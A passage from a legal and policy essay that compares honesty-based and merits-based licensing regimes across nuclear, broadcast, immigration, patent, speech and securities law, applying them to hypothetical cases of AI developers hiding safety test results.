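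The court accepted the NRC's reading of section 186 on three points. An applicant can be liable without knowing that its statement is false. A statement is material if a reasonable member of the regulator's staff should consider the information in their work. Silence on an issue of major importance can also amount to a false statement. Among other omissions, VEPCO did not give the regulator reports by its own geology consultant. The court reasoned that the commission could not protect public health and safety without full and true information, whatever the company's motives for withholding it.

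Lack of intent still affected the penalty. An environmental group argued that the NRC had abused its discretion by setting the penalty as low as $32,500, but the court thought the amount reasonable for a company that had not tried to deceive anyone. The case establishes that an innocent mistake falls within the words that authorise revocation. But the NRC didn't revoke VEPCO's permits, so the case doesn't show that a court would have let a company lose a power station over such a mistake.

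The court also considered when an opinion can be false. The NRC had cleared VEPCO of two charges that were based on a consultant's opinion, because he sincerely held it and had investigated the matter properly. The court saw nothing to suggest that the commission would excuse an insincere opinion, or a false statement of fact disguised as an opinion.

That approach would help with a certificate that an AI model's safeguards are "adequate", because a test of sincerity alone favors overconfident developers. If the authority could also ask whether the developer investigated competently before forming its opinion, Ashdown's managers could not rely on confidence they had never tested. The authority would still need some view of the risk to judge whether the investigation was competent.

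### Complete and accurate information

The NRC came to think that the phrase "material false statement" was doing some harm. After the VEPCO ruling, it applied the phrase to innocent omissions as well as lies, including a case in which someone failed to mention draft reports in oral statements. But most people understood the charge as an accusation of lying. In December 1987 the commission approved a new rule, and the explanation attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987) warned that fear of the label might lead some people to withhold information. Some commenters wanted to keep the label because they believed the same fear would make companies report more fully and promptly.

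The commission decided to reserve the phrase for the worst cases, those involving some element of intent, and to regulate ordinary errors under a more neutral rule. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires information from applicants and licence holders to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", regardless of knowledge or intent. The regulator kept its stronger powers, because breaking the new rule can also lead to a fine or to revocation of a licence.

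The rule's second paragraph imposes a duty of candour. An applicant or licence holder that identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety must notify the NRC within two working days, unless another rule already requires the report. It breaks this duty only if it has itself recognised the significance. Commenters had warned that without this limit, cautious companies would flood the NRC with information. The NRC answered that, under the limit, companies would not have to guess what its staff might consider material.

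The drawback is that a company may avoid recognising what it would then have to report. If Ashdown's engineers mark the pathogen result as "for further study", its managers can claim that nobody had identified a danger. The NRC expected to deal with this by looking for objective signs that a company had understood the information. For an AI developer, these might include an urgent message to the chief executive or a sudden decision to stop testing. However, a developer that never ran the test would have no result to report.

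The NRC rule applies only to applicants and licence holders, but applicants also rely on other people's work. The commission considered a rulemaking to widen the duty but later ended it. RadWaste Monitor reports that the NRC had found only one case of safety-significant bad information in a topical report that an earlier rule did not address. An AI authority would also have to decide whether to extend the duty to outside laboratories that test models for developers.

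The duty also applies to newer types of licence, as a newer part of the reactor rules contains almost identical wording (eCFR, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, June 2026 version). The wording may change, because an executive order requires the NRC to overhaul its rules by 23 November 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026).

### Stricter tests for citizenship and immigration

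In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the government sought to revoke the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, who had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for a visa and later for citizenship. Under one part of the law, it had to show that he had wilfully misrepresented or concealed a material fact and had obtained citizenship by doing so. The US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if misrepresenting it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision. The government doesn't have to prove that the truth would certainly have led to refusal. But Kungys's false statements did not meet even this test on the evidence before the court.

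The same judgment contains a rule much closer to WOKO. Another part of the law treats a person who gives false testimony to obtain an immigration benefit as lacking good moral character, which disqualifies them from citizenship. The court held that this part has no materiality requirement, so even a trivial lie can count. However, the person must have lied aloud, under oath, and to obtain the benefit, so an error in a document or an omission is not enough.

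In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court added a causation requirement. Divna Maslenjak, a Bosnian Serb, had come to the United States as a refugee after telling officials that her husband had avoided military service. He had been an officer in a Bosnian Serb brigade that took part in the Srebrenica massacre. When she applied for citizenship, she swore that she had never lied to immigration officials. A jury convicted her of obtaining citizenship illegally after the trial judge told jurors that the lie need not have influenced the decision to grant it.

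The Supreme Court disagreed with that instruction. The government can prove its case by showing that the hidden facts would themselves have barred the applicant from citizenship. Or it can show that the truth would have led reasonable officials to investigate further, and that they would predictably have found a legal bar. The applicant can still defend herself by proving that she was qualified for citizenship. The court worried that the government could otherwise revoke someone's citizenship over a lie that had played no part in granting it, such as one told out of embarrassment.

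Birchall would have a good defence under this legal test. If the authority had known about the early test, it would have investigated, found the fault in the scoring software and concluded that the model was safe. Under WOKO, the same facts would not help the company.

The English Court of Appeal considered knowledge rather than causation in *AA (Nigeria) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010). The applicant had said he had no criminal convictions, but he had some for motoring offences. Immigration officials had to refuse anyone who made "false representations", even if the falsehood was immaterial or the applicant did not know of it. The government argued that "false" simply meant incorrect.

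The court held that "false" meant dishonest rather than merely incorrect. The word can mean either, but refusal was compulsory and could lead to a long ban on returning to the country, so the court thought it unlikely that the rule was meant to catch innocent mistakes. Ministers had also given assurances that it would not. The dishonesty need not be the applicant's own. If an adviser knowingly includes a forged certificate, officials must refuse the application even if the applicant is unaware of the forgery.

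### How the tests compare

The table includes *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), a patent case that the next part explains.

| Case or rule | Knowledge required | Materiality required | Do omissions count? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOKO | Deliberate deception | None | Yes, if they conceal facts the authority required | FCC may refuse renewal |
| RKO | No proof that particular officials knew or intended to deceive | Facts that may affect the decision | Yes, under a duty to volunteer facts | FCC may refuse renewal |
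| FCC rule, 47 CFR 1.17 | Intent or, in writing, no reasonable basis for belief | Important to the issues | Only if they make a statement incorrect or misleading | FCC sanctions, and criminal penalties for knowing lies |
| VEPCO, section 186 | None | A reasonable staff member should consider the information | Yes, on important issues | Fine or revocation |
| NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.9 | None for accuracy, but the duty to notify depends on recognising the danger | Material or, for the duty to notify, significant for safety or security | Yes | Fine or revocation |
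| Kungys, concealment | Wilful | Natural tendency to influence the decision | Yes | Loss of citizenship |
| Kungys, false testimony | Intent to obtain a benefit | None | No | Loss of citizenship |
| Maslenjak | Knowing | The lie must have played a role in obtaining citizenship | Case concerned false statements | Conviction and loss of citizenship |
| Therasense | Specific intent to deceive | Patent office would have refused the claim, unless the misconduct was egregious | Yes | Whole patent becomes unenforceable |
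| AA (Nigeria) | Dishonesty by the applicant or someone else | None | Yes, as a separate ground if the facts are material | Compulsory refusal |

Courts tend to demand more proof when the consequence is severe and automatic. VEPCO could be liable for an innocent mistake because the regulator could respond with a modest fine. In AA (Nigeria), officials had to refuse the application, and the court limited the rule to dishonesty. There are exceptions, such as WOKO, which lost its whole business over an immaterial lie, although the FCC had been free to renew its licence.

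### Why the patent court changed its test

US patent applicants must disclose any information they have that could affect whether their invention qualifies for a patent. If they deceive the patent office, a court may declare the patent unenforceable for "inequitable conduct". By 2011 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, believed companies were overusing this defence.

Therasense was a dispute over blood sugar test strips. The patent owner, Abbott, had told the US patent office that an earlier patent required a protective membrane when the strip was used with whole blood. It did not mention that it had described the same patent differently to the European Patent Office. The trial judge found inequitable conduct, and the Federal Circuit rewrote the test for inequitable conduct on appeal.

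Under the new test, the accuser must prove that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the patent office, and deception must be the most reasonable explanation of the evidence. Negligence is not enough. The accuser must also prove "but-for" materiality, meaning that the office would not have granted the claim if it had known the truth. Earlier courts had sometimes let strong evidence of materiality make up for weak evidence of intent, which the new test forbids. The court made an exception for egregious acts, such as filing a plainly false affidavit, which count as material whatever effect they had. Four judges dissented on materiality and would have kept a standard closer to the patent office's own rule.

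The majority gave several reasons for the change. Almost any company accused of infringing a patent could gain by alleging inequitable conduct, because a single finding made the whole patent unenforceable and could do the same to related patents. The court cited an estimate that defendants made the allegation in about 80 per cent of infringement cases. The accusation also damaged lawyers' reputations and made trials longer and more expensive. To protect themselves, applicants sent the patent office large amounts of material of marginal value, which made it harder for examiners to find what was important.

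### Does the same reasoning apply to safety licences?

The worry about excessive disclosure applies directly to AI companies, which could run many thousands of tests before applying for a licence. If a company could lose its licence over any omission, it might submit every raw log file and leave officials to search for the few results that mattered. The NRC's commenters feared much the same. But a company can also deliberately hide a bad result among the files, so the authority would need a way to require a clear summary as well as the records.

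The incentive to allege deception is weaker in licensing than in patent cases. In a patent case, the defendant usually makes the allegation, and escapes liability if it succeeds. In licensing, the authority normally decides whether to pursue a false statement, and it gains nothing comparable from a refusal. Competitors can still have a reason to make accusations. RKO's rivals pressed the FCC about General Tire for years, partly because they wanted the Boston channel for themselves. Two companies cannot broadcast on the same channel, but an AI authority could license any number of models, so a rival would gain less from getting one refused, though it would still gain something from a delay.

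When a court finds inequitable conduct, its only remedy is to hold the patent unenforceable. A licensing authority can have milder options, such as fining a company for a careless error or asking it to correct the application, and can refuse the licence if the company lied. The law can then cover innocent errors without putting a company out of business for each one.

A but-for test would also defeat an integrity-only rule, under which the truth about a danger never leads to refusal. Suppose Ashdown hides its pathogen result and the authority finds out. Ashdown could correctly argue that its lie made no difference, because an honest application would have succeeded. Every lie about danger would be immaterial for the same reason. The natural-tendency test from Kungys has a similar weakness, because it also depends on a falsehood's influence on the decision.

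An integrity-only rule therefore needs either another definition of materiality or, following WOKO, no materiality requirement for deliberate lies. The definition could be adapted from VEPCO, so that information is material if a reasonable official should consider it in doing their job. This would work only if the job includes something besides granting licences, such as monitoring released models or warning other agencies. Under merits review the problem does not arise, because the authority could have refused Ashdown a licence over the hidden result.

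The standard of proof affects how many dangerous models get through. If the authority had to prove specific intent, and so could act on only a fifth of lies instead of half, the integrity-only rule in the original example would let through 9.4 dangerous models instead of 8.5. An authority that uses both grounds would let through 3.78 instead of 3.15, a smaller increase because merits review still catches some of the liars.

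A looser standard harms safe applicants instead. Suppose 30 per cent of the 90 safe applicants make an innocent error, the authority finds half of these errors, and it must refuse a licence for each. It would turn away 13.5 safe models on average, more than the nine that merits review wrongly refuses in the original example. Those refusals would prevent no danger. This is a good reason to require proof of deception before refusal, as the English court did in AA (Nigeria), but a much weaker reason to excuse a deliberate lie that made no difference.

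## Court rulings that limit refusal on the merits

A licensing authority that can clearly refuse liars may still have to license an honest applicant with a dangerous product if general law prevents it from judging the danger. US constitutional and administrative law pushes legislatures towards precise grounds for refusal, quick decisions and fair hearings, most strongly where a licence affects speech or another constitutional right. Even in those cases, the Supreme Court has accepted refusals based on the activity's effects, as long as the law defines the ground closely enough. No ruling discussed here requires an authority to judge only the honesty of the application.

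### Permits to march and to show films

On Good Friday 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested civil rights marchers who had walked four blocks without a parade permit. A city ordinance let the commissioners refuse a permit whenever they thought "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. A representative of the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the leaders, had asked for a permit, and Commissioner Connor told her he would "picket you over to the City Jail".

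In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction for marching without a permit, holding that a law requiring a licence for speech must give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Birmingham's grounds for refusing a permit included "safety", so an AI law that let an authority refuse any model it considered "unsafe" would be open to the same objection if releasing a model counts as speech. But the court did not object to a city controlling its traffic. It contrasted Birmingham with New Hampshire, where officials had to issue a permit unless the march would unduly disturb other people's use of the streets. That test concerns the effects of the march rather than the honesty of the application.

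The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) deals with procedure. A Baltimore cinema operator showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. He argued that the whole system was unlawful because a banned film stayed banned until the exhibitor won an appeal. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six. The state's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, though exhibitors may have appealed only the worst decisions.

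The court allowed states to require that films be submitted for review before they are shown, but imposed three conditions. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, must either license it or go to court within a short fixed period, and must leave the final decision to a judge who rules promptly. Two justices would have banned film censorship altogether.

The burden of proof is the hardest of these conditions to reconcile with safety licensing. Under *Freedman*, the state has to show that a film is obscene, the reverse of the burden in drug law. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, the authority could still refuse Ashdown, whose application describes the help its model gives with pathogens. It would have no such evidence against a developer that had never tested its model. In the formal model, the authority licensed a larger number of dangerous models when it presumed untested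 ones safe. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by making specified tests part of a complete application and requiring the authority to prove danger from the results.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the procedures required by *Freedman* are unnecessary for rules on the time, place and manner of speech that take no account of what people say. Chicago's park officials could refuse a permit for a large event if the application was incomplete or contained a material falsehood, or if the event would present an unreasonable danger to health or safety. The court found these grounds specific and objective enough, even though the rules provided only that officials "may" refuse. The case is strong evidence that a legislature can list both honesty and risk as grounds for refusing a permit, at least when officials do not have to judge the content of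 the speech.

### Firearm permits that officials must issue

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) applied a similar distinction to guns. New York gave an unrestricted licence to carry a handgun in public only to people who showed "proper cause". State courts interpreted this as a greater need for self-defence than the general public had, and living in a dangerous area was not enough. Two applicants without such a need challenged the rule. The Supreme Court held that it violated the constitutional right to bear arms, because the state could not show a historical tradition of limiting public carry to people with special needs.

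The court counted 43 states that issue licences on objective criteria instead. Lawyers call these "shall-issue" laws, because officials must grant a permit to anyone who meets the conditions. In a footnote, the court said its reasoning did not imply that these laws were unconstitutional. They appeared to contain only "narrow, objective, and definite standards", a phrase it took from *Shuttlesworth*, and did not require officials to appraise facts and form an opinion. The court did not rule out challenges to these laws if long waits or very high fees kept ordinary people from carrying guns.

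A shall-issue permit leaves the official little choice, but unlike an integrity-only licence, it still depends on the applicant's risk. Applicants often have to pass a background check or a firearms safety course. Someone who truthfully reports a disqualifying conviction doesn't get the permit, because the legislature has already decided that people with such convictions are too dangerous to carry guns. The nearest AI equivalent is a fixed pass mark, which Ashdown would miss however honestly it reported its result.

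*Bruen* also has limited force outside gun law. The court relied on the text of the Second Amendment and the history of gun regulation, and neither gives anyone a right to release an AI model. The ruling shows what the court considers an acceptable licence for a constitutionally protected activity. Legislatures can also respond to such a ruling by restricting what licence holders may do. After *Bruen*, New York greatly expanded the list of places where even a licence holder may not carry a gun. A government that had to license every honest AI developer could likewise restrict what developers do with their licensed models.

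### Whether a model is speech

Whether these rulings apply to frontier AI depends largely on whether the First Amendment protects a model's code, its weights or its outputs. Weights are the numbers, often trillions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis from two organisations concerned with AI risk, the Supreme Court has not decided the question for software or for the text that language models generate. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat code, weights and outputs differently.

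Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable programming languages and discuss them with one another. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held that the licensing system unlawfully restrained speech, though it did not extend its reasoning to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The ruling never bound other courts, and it lost its force when the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case. But it shows that judges can apply the film-censorship rules to a software licence.

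Mark and Scher argue that weights resemble object code because nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine instead of conveying ideas to a person. This argument is limited, since the law protects a film even though nobody reads the numbers in its digital file. Their better argument is about function, since a film file reproduces something its makers chose to express, while weights can generate text that nobody has yet written. Critics reply that a language model's function is itself expressive, so courts can't regulate the model without regulating the expression.

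The position on outputs is almost the reverse. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that a person produces with a model, as they protect other ways of amplifying a person's speech, but will not treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own. Salib, a legal scholar whose article they discuss, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. Volokh, another scholar, stresses the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda, even though its authors had no constitutional rights to assert, and on his reasoning people could have a right to receive a model's answers whether or not the model has rights. Mark and Scher reply that having an audience is not enough to make something speech, because someone must also intend to communicate. That reply is weaker when a user asks for an essay and publishes the result.

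Volokh's argument applies directly to a deployment licence, which controls whether the public can receive a model's outputs. It applies less directly to a training licence, which controls a large computation before the model has produced anything for the public. A developer could still argue that a training licence restricts its use of protected algorithms, but courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. Mark and Scher cite a ruling that sellers of automated trading software had to register with the federal commodities regulator, as well as cases on code for making untraceable guns.

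### How much danger the government would have to show

If the First Amendment applies, courts next ask whether the licence targets the content of speech. A rule that targets content must survive "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to restrict little more speech than it needs to. Other rules face a more lenient test, under which an important interest can be enough. Safety tests for language models are hard to classify. A test for usable weapons instructions examines what the model writes, but its purpose is to prevent people from building weapons.

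Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for both outcomes. They argue that a ban on releasing models that help with biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny, and compare it to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government forbid training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. They are less confident that courts would accept restrictions based on the fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, which some courts may find too abstract. If they are right, refusing Ashdown because of a measured pathogen result would be easier to defend in court than refusing a developer because its model might one day resist human control.

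The comparison with *Holder* is useful but incomplete, because that law restricted help given directly to named terrorist groups, while refusing a deployment licence would keep a model from everyone, including the great majority who would use it lawfully. A court might ask why the authority had not required better safeguards or restricted access to the dangerous functions. A licensing law would be easier to defend if it let the authority grant a licence with such conditions before resorting to refusal.

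The main legal advantage of an integrity-only rule is that the government would not have to defend any judgment about dangerous content. The rule could still be challenged under the First Amendment. Developers would still need permission before release, so an authority that took years to check an application could face the same complaint as Maryland's censors. A duty to publish test results also compels speech, which US courts limit.

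### When an applicant is entitled to a licence

The Constitution also requires fair procedure, or "due process", before the government takes away a person's property, and a licence can count as property. In the leading case, *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract and gave him no reason or hearing. As Mark and Scher explain, he lost because he merely hoped for renewal. To claim due process, he needed a "legitimate claim of entitlement", and his contract gave him none after the first year.

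Under *Roth*, it matters whether a licensing authority "must grant" or "may grant" a licence. Ashdown can claim an entitlement under a statute that requires the authority to license every complete and honest application, but not under one that lets the authority refuse at its discretion. An integrity-only rule would therefore narrow the grounds for refusal and strengthen the applicant's claim to a hearing on them. Birchall could demand a hearing on whether its managers knew the list of tests was incomplete, just as RKO was entitled to one on whether it knew its financial reports were wrong. The law is clearer for existing licence holders than for first-time applicants.

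The hearing has to address the issue that determines the decision. Georgia used to suspend the driving licence of any uninsured driver who was involved in an accident and did not post security for possible damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required the state to hold a hearing before suspension on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable. By analogy, an authority that revokes an AI licence should hear evidence on its reason for revoking it, whether that reason is lying or danger.

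How much procedure the Constitution requires depends on the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision, and the burden on the government. In emergencies, the government can act before holding a hearing. Courts have let officials seize diseased food before hearing from its owner, and Mark and Scher expect them to allow a similar delay if a licensed model presents an imminent danger.

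### A chance to correct violations

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act also protects holders of US federal licences. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must normally notify the holder in writing of the conduct at issue and give the holder a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying. The agency can skip both if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

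Suppose the authority had licensed Birchall before learning of the missing test. If a clerk had lost the page, Birchall would get a chance to supply it. But the managers left the test out deliberately, so the exception for wilfulness would probably apply and the authority could start revocation at once. For initial applications, the section requires much less of the agency, mainly that it complete its proceedings within a reasonable time.

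The safety exception in section 558(c) removes the requirement to warn a licensee before revoking its licence, but the power to revoke has to come from the licensing statute. If that statute allowed revocation only for false statements, the authority could not use section 558(c) to withdraw Ashdown's licence, however urgent the danger.

Mark and Scher recommend licences that lapse unless the holder renews them in time, so that developers do not gain an indefinite entitlement. But under section 558(c), a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a proper and timely renewal application. Unless Congress wrote a different rule, a slow authority could therefore leave a model on the market for months after its licence was due to expire.

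### Who decides what a safety standard means

Merits review usually depends on interpreting a broad phrase such as "adequate safety". Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Mark and Scher point out that a thorough, well-reasoned and consistent agency interpretation may still help persuade them.

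Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. The court then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency has reasoned properly within it. Courts also still defer to agencies' findings of fact. A licensing authority would be much less vulnerable to challenge under a statute that named biological weapons and told it to decide which safeguards were sufficient than under one that merely required models to be "safe", if the authority took this to include their effects on employment.

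Integrity grounds also need interpretation. In the VEPCO case, the Fourth Circuit accepted the nuclear regulator's view that silence can be a "material false statement". An AI authority that wanted to apply that phrase to an omitted test would now have to convince a court that this was the best reading. It would also struggle to review the merits under an integrity-only statute by calling an application "incomplete" until the applicant proves safety. Drafters can avoid both disputes by defining omissions and completeness in the statute.

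A related doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models is such a question, and they find that no existing agency has the necessary power. A duty to report may be easier to base on existing law. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on supplies for national defence, lets the president collect information. Mark and Scher think this power might cover reports on large training runs, but they do not think the Act would let the government block a model's release.

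Definite criteria also take time to write. For a significant rule, Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days or more, and a second review of up to 90 days. New reporting forms need a separate approval, which they estimate takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this process. This would let the authority replace an outdated test quickly but give developers less warning of the standard they must meet.

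### Authorisation under EU law

European law reaches a similar compromise for many ordinary services. Article 10 of the EU Services Directive (2006) requires national authorisation schemes to use criteria that prevent arbitrary decisions. The criteria must be justified by the public interest, proportionate, clear, objective and published in advance. The authority must grant authorisation once an applicant meets the conditions, and it must give reasons for any refusal so that the applicant can challenge it in court.

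In American terms, this is close to a shall-issue rule, but it is not an integrity-only rule, because a country can base its criteria on public interests such as public security, public health and consumer protection. Under Article 9, a country can require a licence only if it needs one. One accepted reason is that a later inspection would come too late to be effective. That reason fits a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. It fits less well when the developer keeps the weights and can switch off a public website.

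The directive might not govern an AI licence, because it excludes several heavily regulated sectors, including financial services and healthcare, and specific EU legislation takes priority over it. The E-Commerce Directive (2000) is a bigger obstacle for individual countries, because it forbids them to require prior authorisation aimed specifically at online services. A national licence for chatbots might therefore fail before a court considered Article 10, whether the licence tested honesty or risk.

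### Drugs and nuclear reactors

US drug and nuclear law shows how far merits review can go where the licensed activity is not speech. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA must refuse a new drug if the company's tests do not show that it is safe. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a reactor if, in its opinion, the licence would be "inimical" to public health and safety. Regulators have applied both statutes for decades, although both require experts to weigh uncertain evidence and the nuclear standard is broad.

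Economic regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, because the Constitution does not treat freedom to do business as a fundamental right. If releasing model weights is like selling a drug, Congress could place the burden of proof on the developer, as it does for drugs. The agency would still have to explain its decisions, since a court can overturn a refusal that ignores important evidence or contradicts the facts.

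If releasing weights is speech, Congress would have to follow the cases on marches and films more closely. It could name the prohibited abilities, set a pass mark and a short deadline, and require the authority to prove in court that a model had failed. Such a law could still stop Ashdown. But if a developer honestly reported a danger that was not on the list, the authority would have to license that developer until it or the legislature amended the criteria.

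## Statistical studies of disclosure-based and merit-based approval

US securities law contains the closest working example of a rule that judges only the honesty of the application. A company selling shares to the public must describe its business and finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can stop the sale if the description is false or incomplete, but not because the shares are a bad investment. But many US states have required their own officials to judge the investment itself, so economists have been able to compare the two systems within one country and sometimes for the same shares.

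### How the SEC can stop an offering

Section 8 of the Securities Act of 1933, in the U.S. Code (2012), lets a company's registration statement take effect twenty days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. If the statement is plainly incomplete or inaccurate on an important point, the SEC can hold a hearing and block it until the company amends it. If the SEC later discovers an untrue or missing material fact, it can issue a stop order, which suspends the registration. The SEC can demand the company's books while it investigates, and it can also issue a stop order if the company obstructs the investigation. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Issues Stop Order For Registered Offering* (2013) describes an order against Counseling International, which had amended its statement five times without disclosing who controlled the company.

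Under section 8, the SEC can issue a stop order without proving that the company knew its statement was false. The consequence is mild, because the order ends once the company corrects the statement. The FDA, by contrast, makes a company that committed fraud start again with a new application. Under a rule like section 8, Birchall could get its licence back by adding the missing test.

Section 23 of the Securities Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Unlawful representations*, makes it illegal to tell buyers that the SEC has approved a security's merits or found its registration statement accurate. An integrity-only AI licence would need a similar ban, since customers might easily assume the government considers a "licensed" model safe.

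Securities law also avoids the materiality problem that an integrity-only AI licence would create, because a fact can be material if investors would care about it.

The SEC still has some informal influence over honest companies. An amendment restarts the twenty-day wait unless the SEC consents to it, and the SEC can also shorten the wait. A company that wants to sell its shares quickly therefore has a reason to accept the SEC's suggestions, even when the SEC could not lawfully refuse the offering.

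### Merit review in Kansas

Kansas introduced merit review in 1911 with the first of the state "blue sky" laws, named after schemes with no more substance than the sky. Mahoney and Mei (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*, explain that the state's bank commissioner could permit a sale only if he judged that the security "promises a fair return". Companies disclosed their finances to him, not to investors. A company committed a crime if it sold securities or did any other business in Kansas before he approved its application. Under a typical law of this kind, officials could also inspect a company's property and charge it for their travel.

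Twenty-four other states passed blue sky laws by the end of 1913, and every state except Nevada had one by the early 1930s. The Supreme Court upheld them in 1917. According to Legal History Blog (2009), Justice McKenna accepted the officials' broad powers because valuing securities was "a complex problem" that required skill, and because companies could challenge a refusal in court.

The commissioner, J.N. Dolley, was a small-town banker who had campaigned for the law. An early study of his records found that 111 companies applied in the first two years and that he approved 49. Dolley claimed in his 1912 report, quoted in Agrawal (2013), *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy and Performance*, that his department had investigated at least 1,400 companies and given permits to fewer than 100. He may have counted companies that never formally applied. On the study's figures,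 56 per cent of applicants went without approval, and on Dolley's, more than 90 per cent of the companies investigated did.

Some refusals clearly had nothing to do with dishonesty. In 1924 Missouri turned down Continental Gas and Electric, a 12-year-old company that wanted to raise at least $5 million to buy control of a Kansas City power company. Agrawal reports that the state official thought the power company was worth too little to justify the offering.

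Some of the pressure for strict laws probably came from banks that were losing deposits to sellers of securities. Mahoney (2003), in *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, studied when 47 states adopted their laws and which type they chose. The strength of progressive lobbies heavily influenced whether a state adopted a law, but the number of small banks competing with securities salesmen had more influence on the type. Small banks also made higher profits under stricter laws. These results are what one would expect from regulatory capture, but they don't show that any particular official favoured a bank or that the companies refused approval were sound.

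Bankers who sold securities got around the laws by advertising by post and completing the sale in another state. In the 1920s, their lobbyists also won exemptions for shares listed on an exchange and for companies with a recent record of profits. Large, established companies could therefore often escape the review that new companies relying on local investors still faced. When Congress created the federal system in 1933, its drafters chose public disclosure over merit review but let states keep their own laws.

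### Apple's share offering in 1980

Apple Computer first sold shares to the public on 12 December 1980. The New York Times report *An 'Orderly' Debut For Apple* (Cole, 1980) describes how investors bought five million shares at $22 each, and the price closed at $28.75 that day. Officials in Massachusetts had barred the offering as "too risky". According to Fast Company Middle East, the state prohibited companies from selling shares at more than 20 times earnings per share, and Apple's price was about 90 times its earnings per share.

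Investors who would have bought at the offering price missed a gain of 31 per cent in a day and a far larger one over the following decades. The state refused the offering by applying a fixed numerical limit, so the decision had little to do with Apple's honesty and did not depend on a reviewer's poor judgment of computers. A regulator that uses a published pass mark can still reject good products if the number is a poor measure of risk.

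Other states also had doubts. The underwriters didn't try to sell the shares in Illinois because of its strict laws. Texas approved them, but an official there called the decision "a close call". The shares were not offered in 20 states, in some cases only because the underwriters expected few buyers. The success of other technology companies didn't persuade Massachusetts either. R Street's *If we had it to do over again, we would have barred* takes its title from an official's remark about Genentech, a biotechnology company. Genentech's shares had risen from $35 to $86 on their first day two months earlier and had since fallen to $39.

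Apple is a memorable example because it became one of the world's most valuable companies. The same price limit would also have stopped companies that later collapsed, but those are largely forgotten. To judge whether reviewers chose well, researchers need to follow all the offerings they accepted and refused.

### Did reviewers choose better investments?

Hilke (1987), in *Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations*, tried to measure the effect of merit review for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. He took samples of shares and investment funds registered with the SEC in 1973, 1976 and 1979, and compared the later returns of those that qualified for sale in states with strict merit review with those of the whole sample. Every offering had already met the federal disclosure rules, so the comparison measures what merit review added to disclosure.

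Merit review made little difference to what investors earned. Returns on the shares that qualified in strict states varied about 11 per cent less than those of the full sample, but were also about 4 per cent lower on average. Only the reduction in risk was statistically significant. A cautious investor who owned only one or two shares might have welcomed lower risk in exchange for a lower return, while an investor with many shares could have reduced risk with less loss of return by diversifying.

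The reviewers also disagreed with one another. In some years, nearly half of the investment funds failed to qualify in at least one strict state, but hardly any failed in all of them. States excluded good and bad performers at similar rates, and Hilke thought the pattern looked close to random. Several of the excluded funds had invested in new technology, gold or oil and did very well in the 1970s. States had judged them to be threats to investors under rules based on earlier markets.

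The study may miss some of the benefits of merit review. Strict states limited underwriters' fees and the cheap shares insiders could buy before an offering. A company that improved its terms to satisfy Ohio would probably have offered the same terms in New York. Investors in both states would then have gained, and the comparison would show no difference. Hilke also couldn't follow offerings sold within a single state, where a fraudulent promoter might have hoped to attract less attention. His results are good evidence that officials were poor at predicting returns among companies that had already made full disclosures, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many frauds the officials deterred.

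Researchers also dispute whether mandatory disclosure does any good. Stigler (1964) compared new shares sold in the 1920s with new shares sold after the SEC began work. Relative to the market, buyers did little better on average in the later period, although their returns varied less. Friend and Herman (1964) challenged his data and interpretation. Jarrell (1981) also found that federal registration was followed by lower risk but not by higher returns. Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because the Depression and the Second World War also changed the economy, and because risky companies could respond to the law by raising money privately. None of these studies compares honest disclosure with merit review, so they provide evidence about whether disclosure is worth requiring but not about which ground for refusal is better.

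### Did the laws help companies grow?

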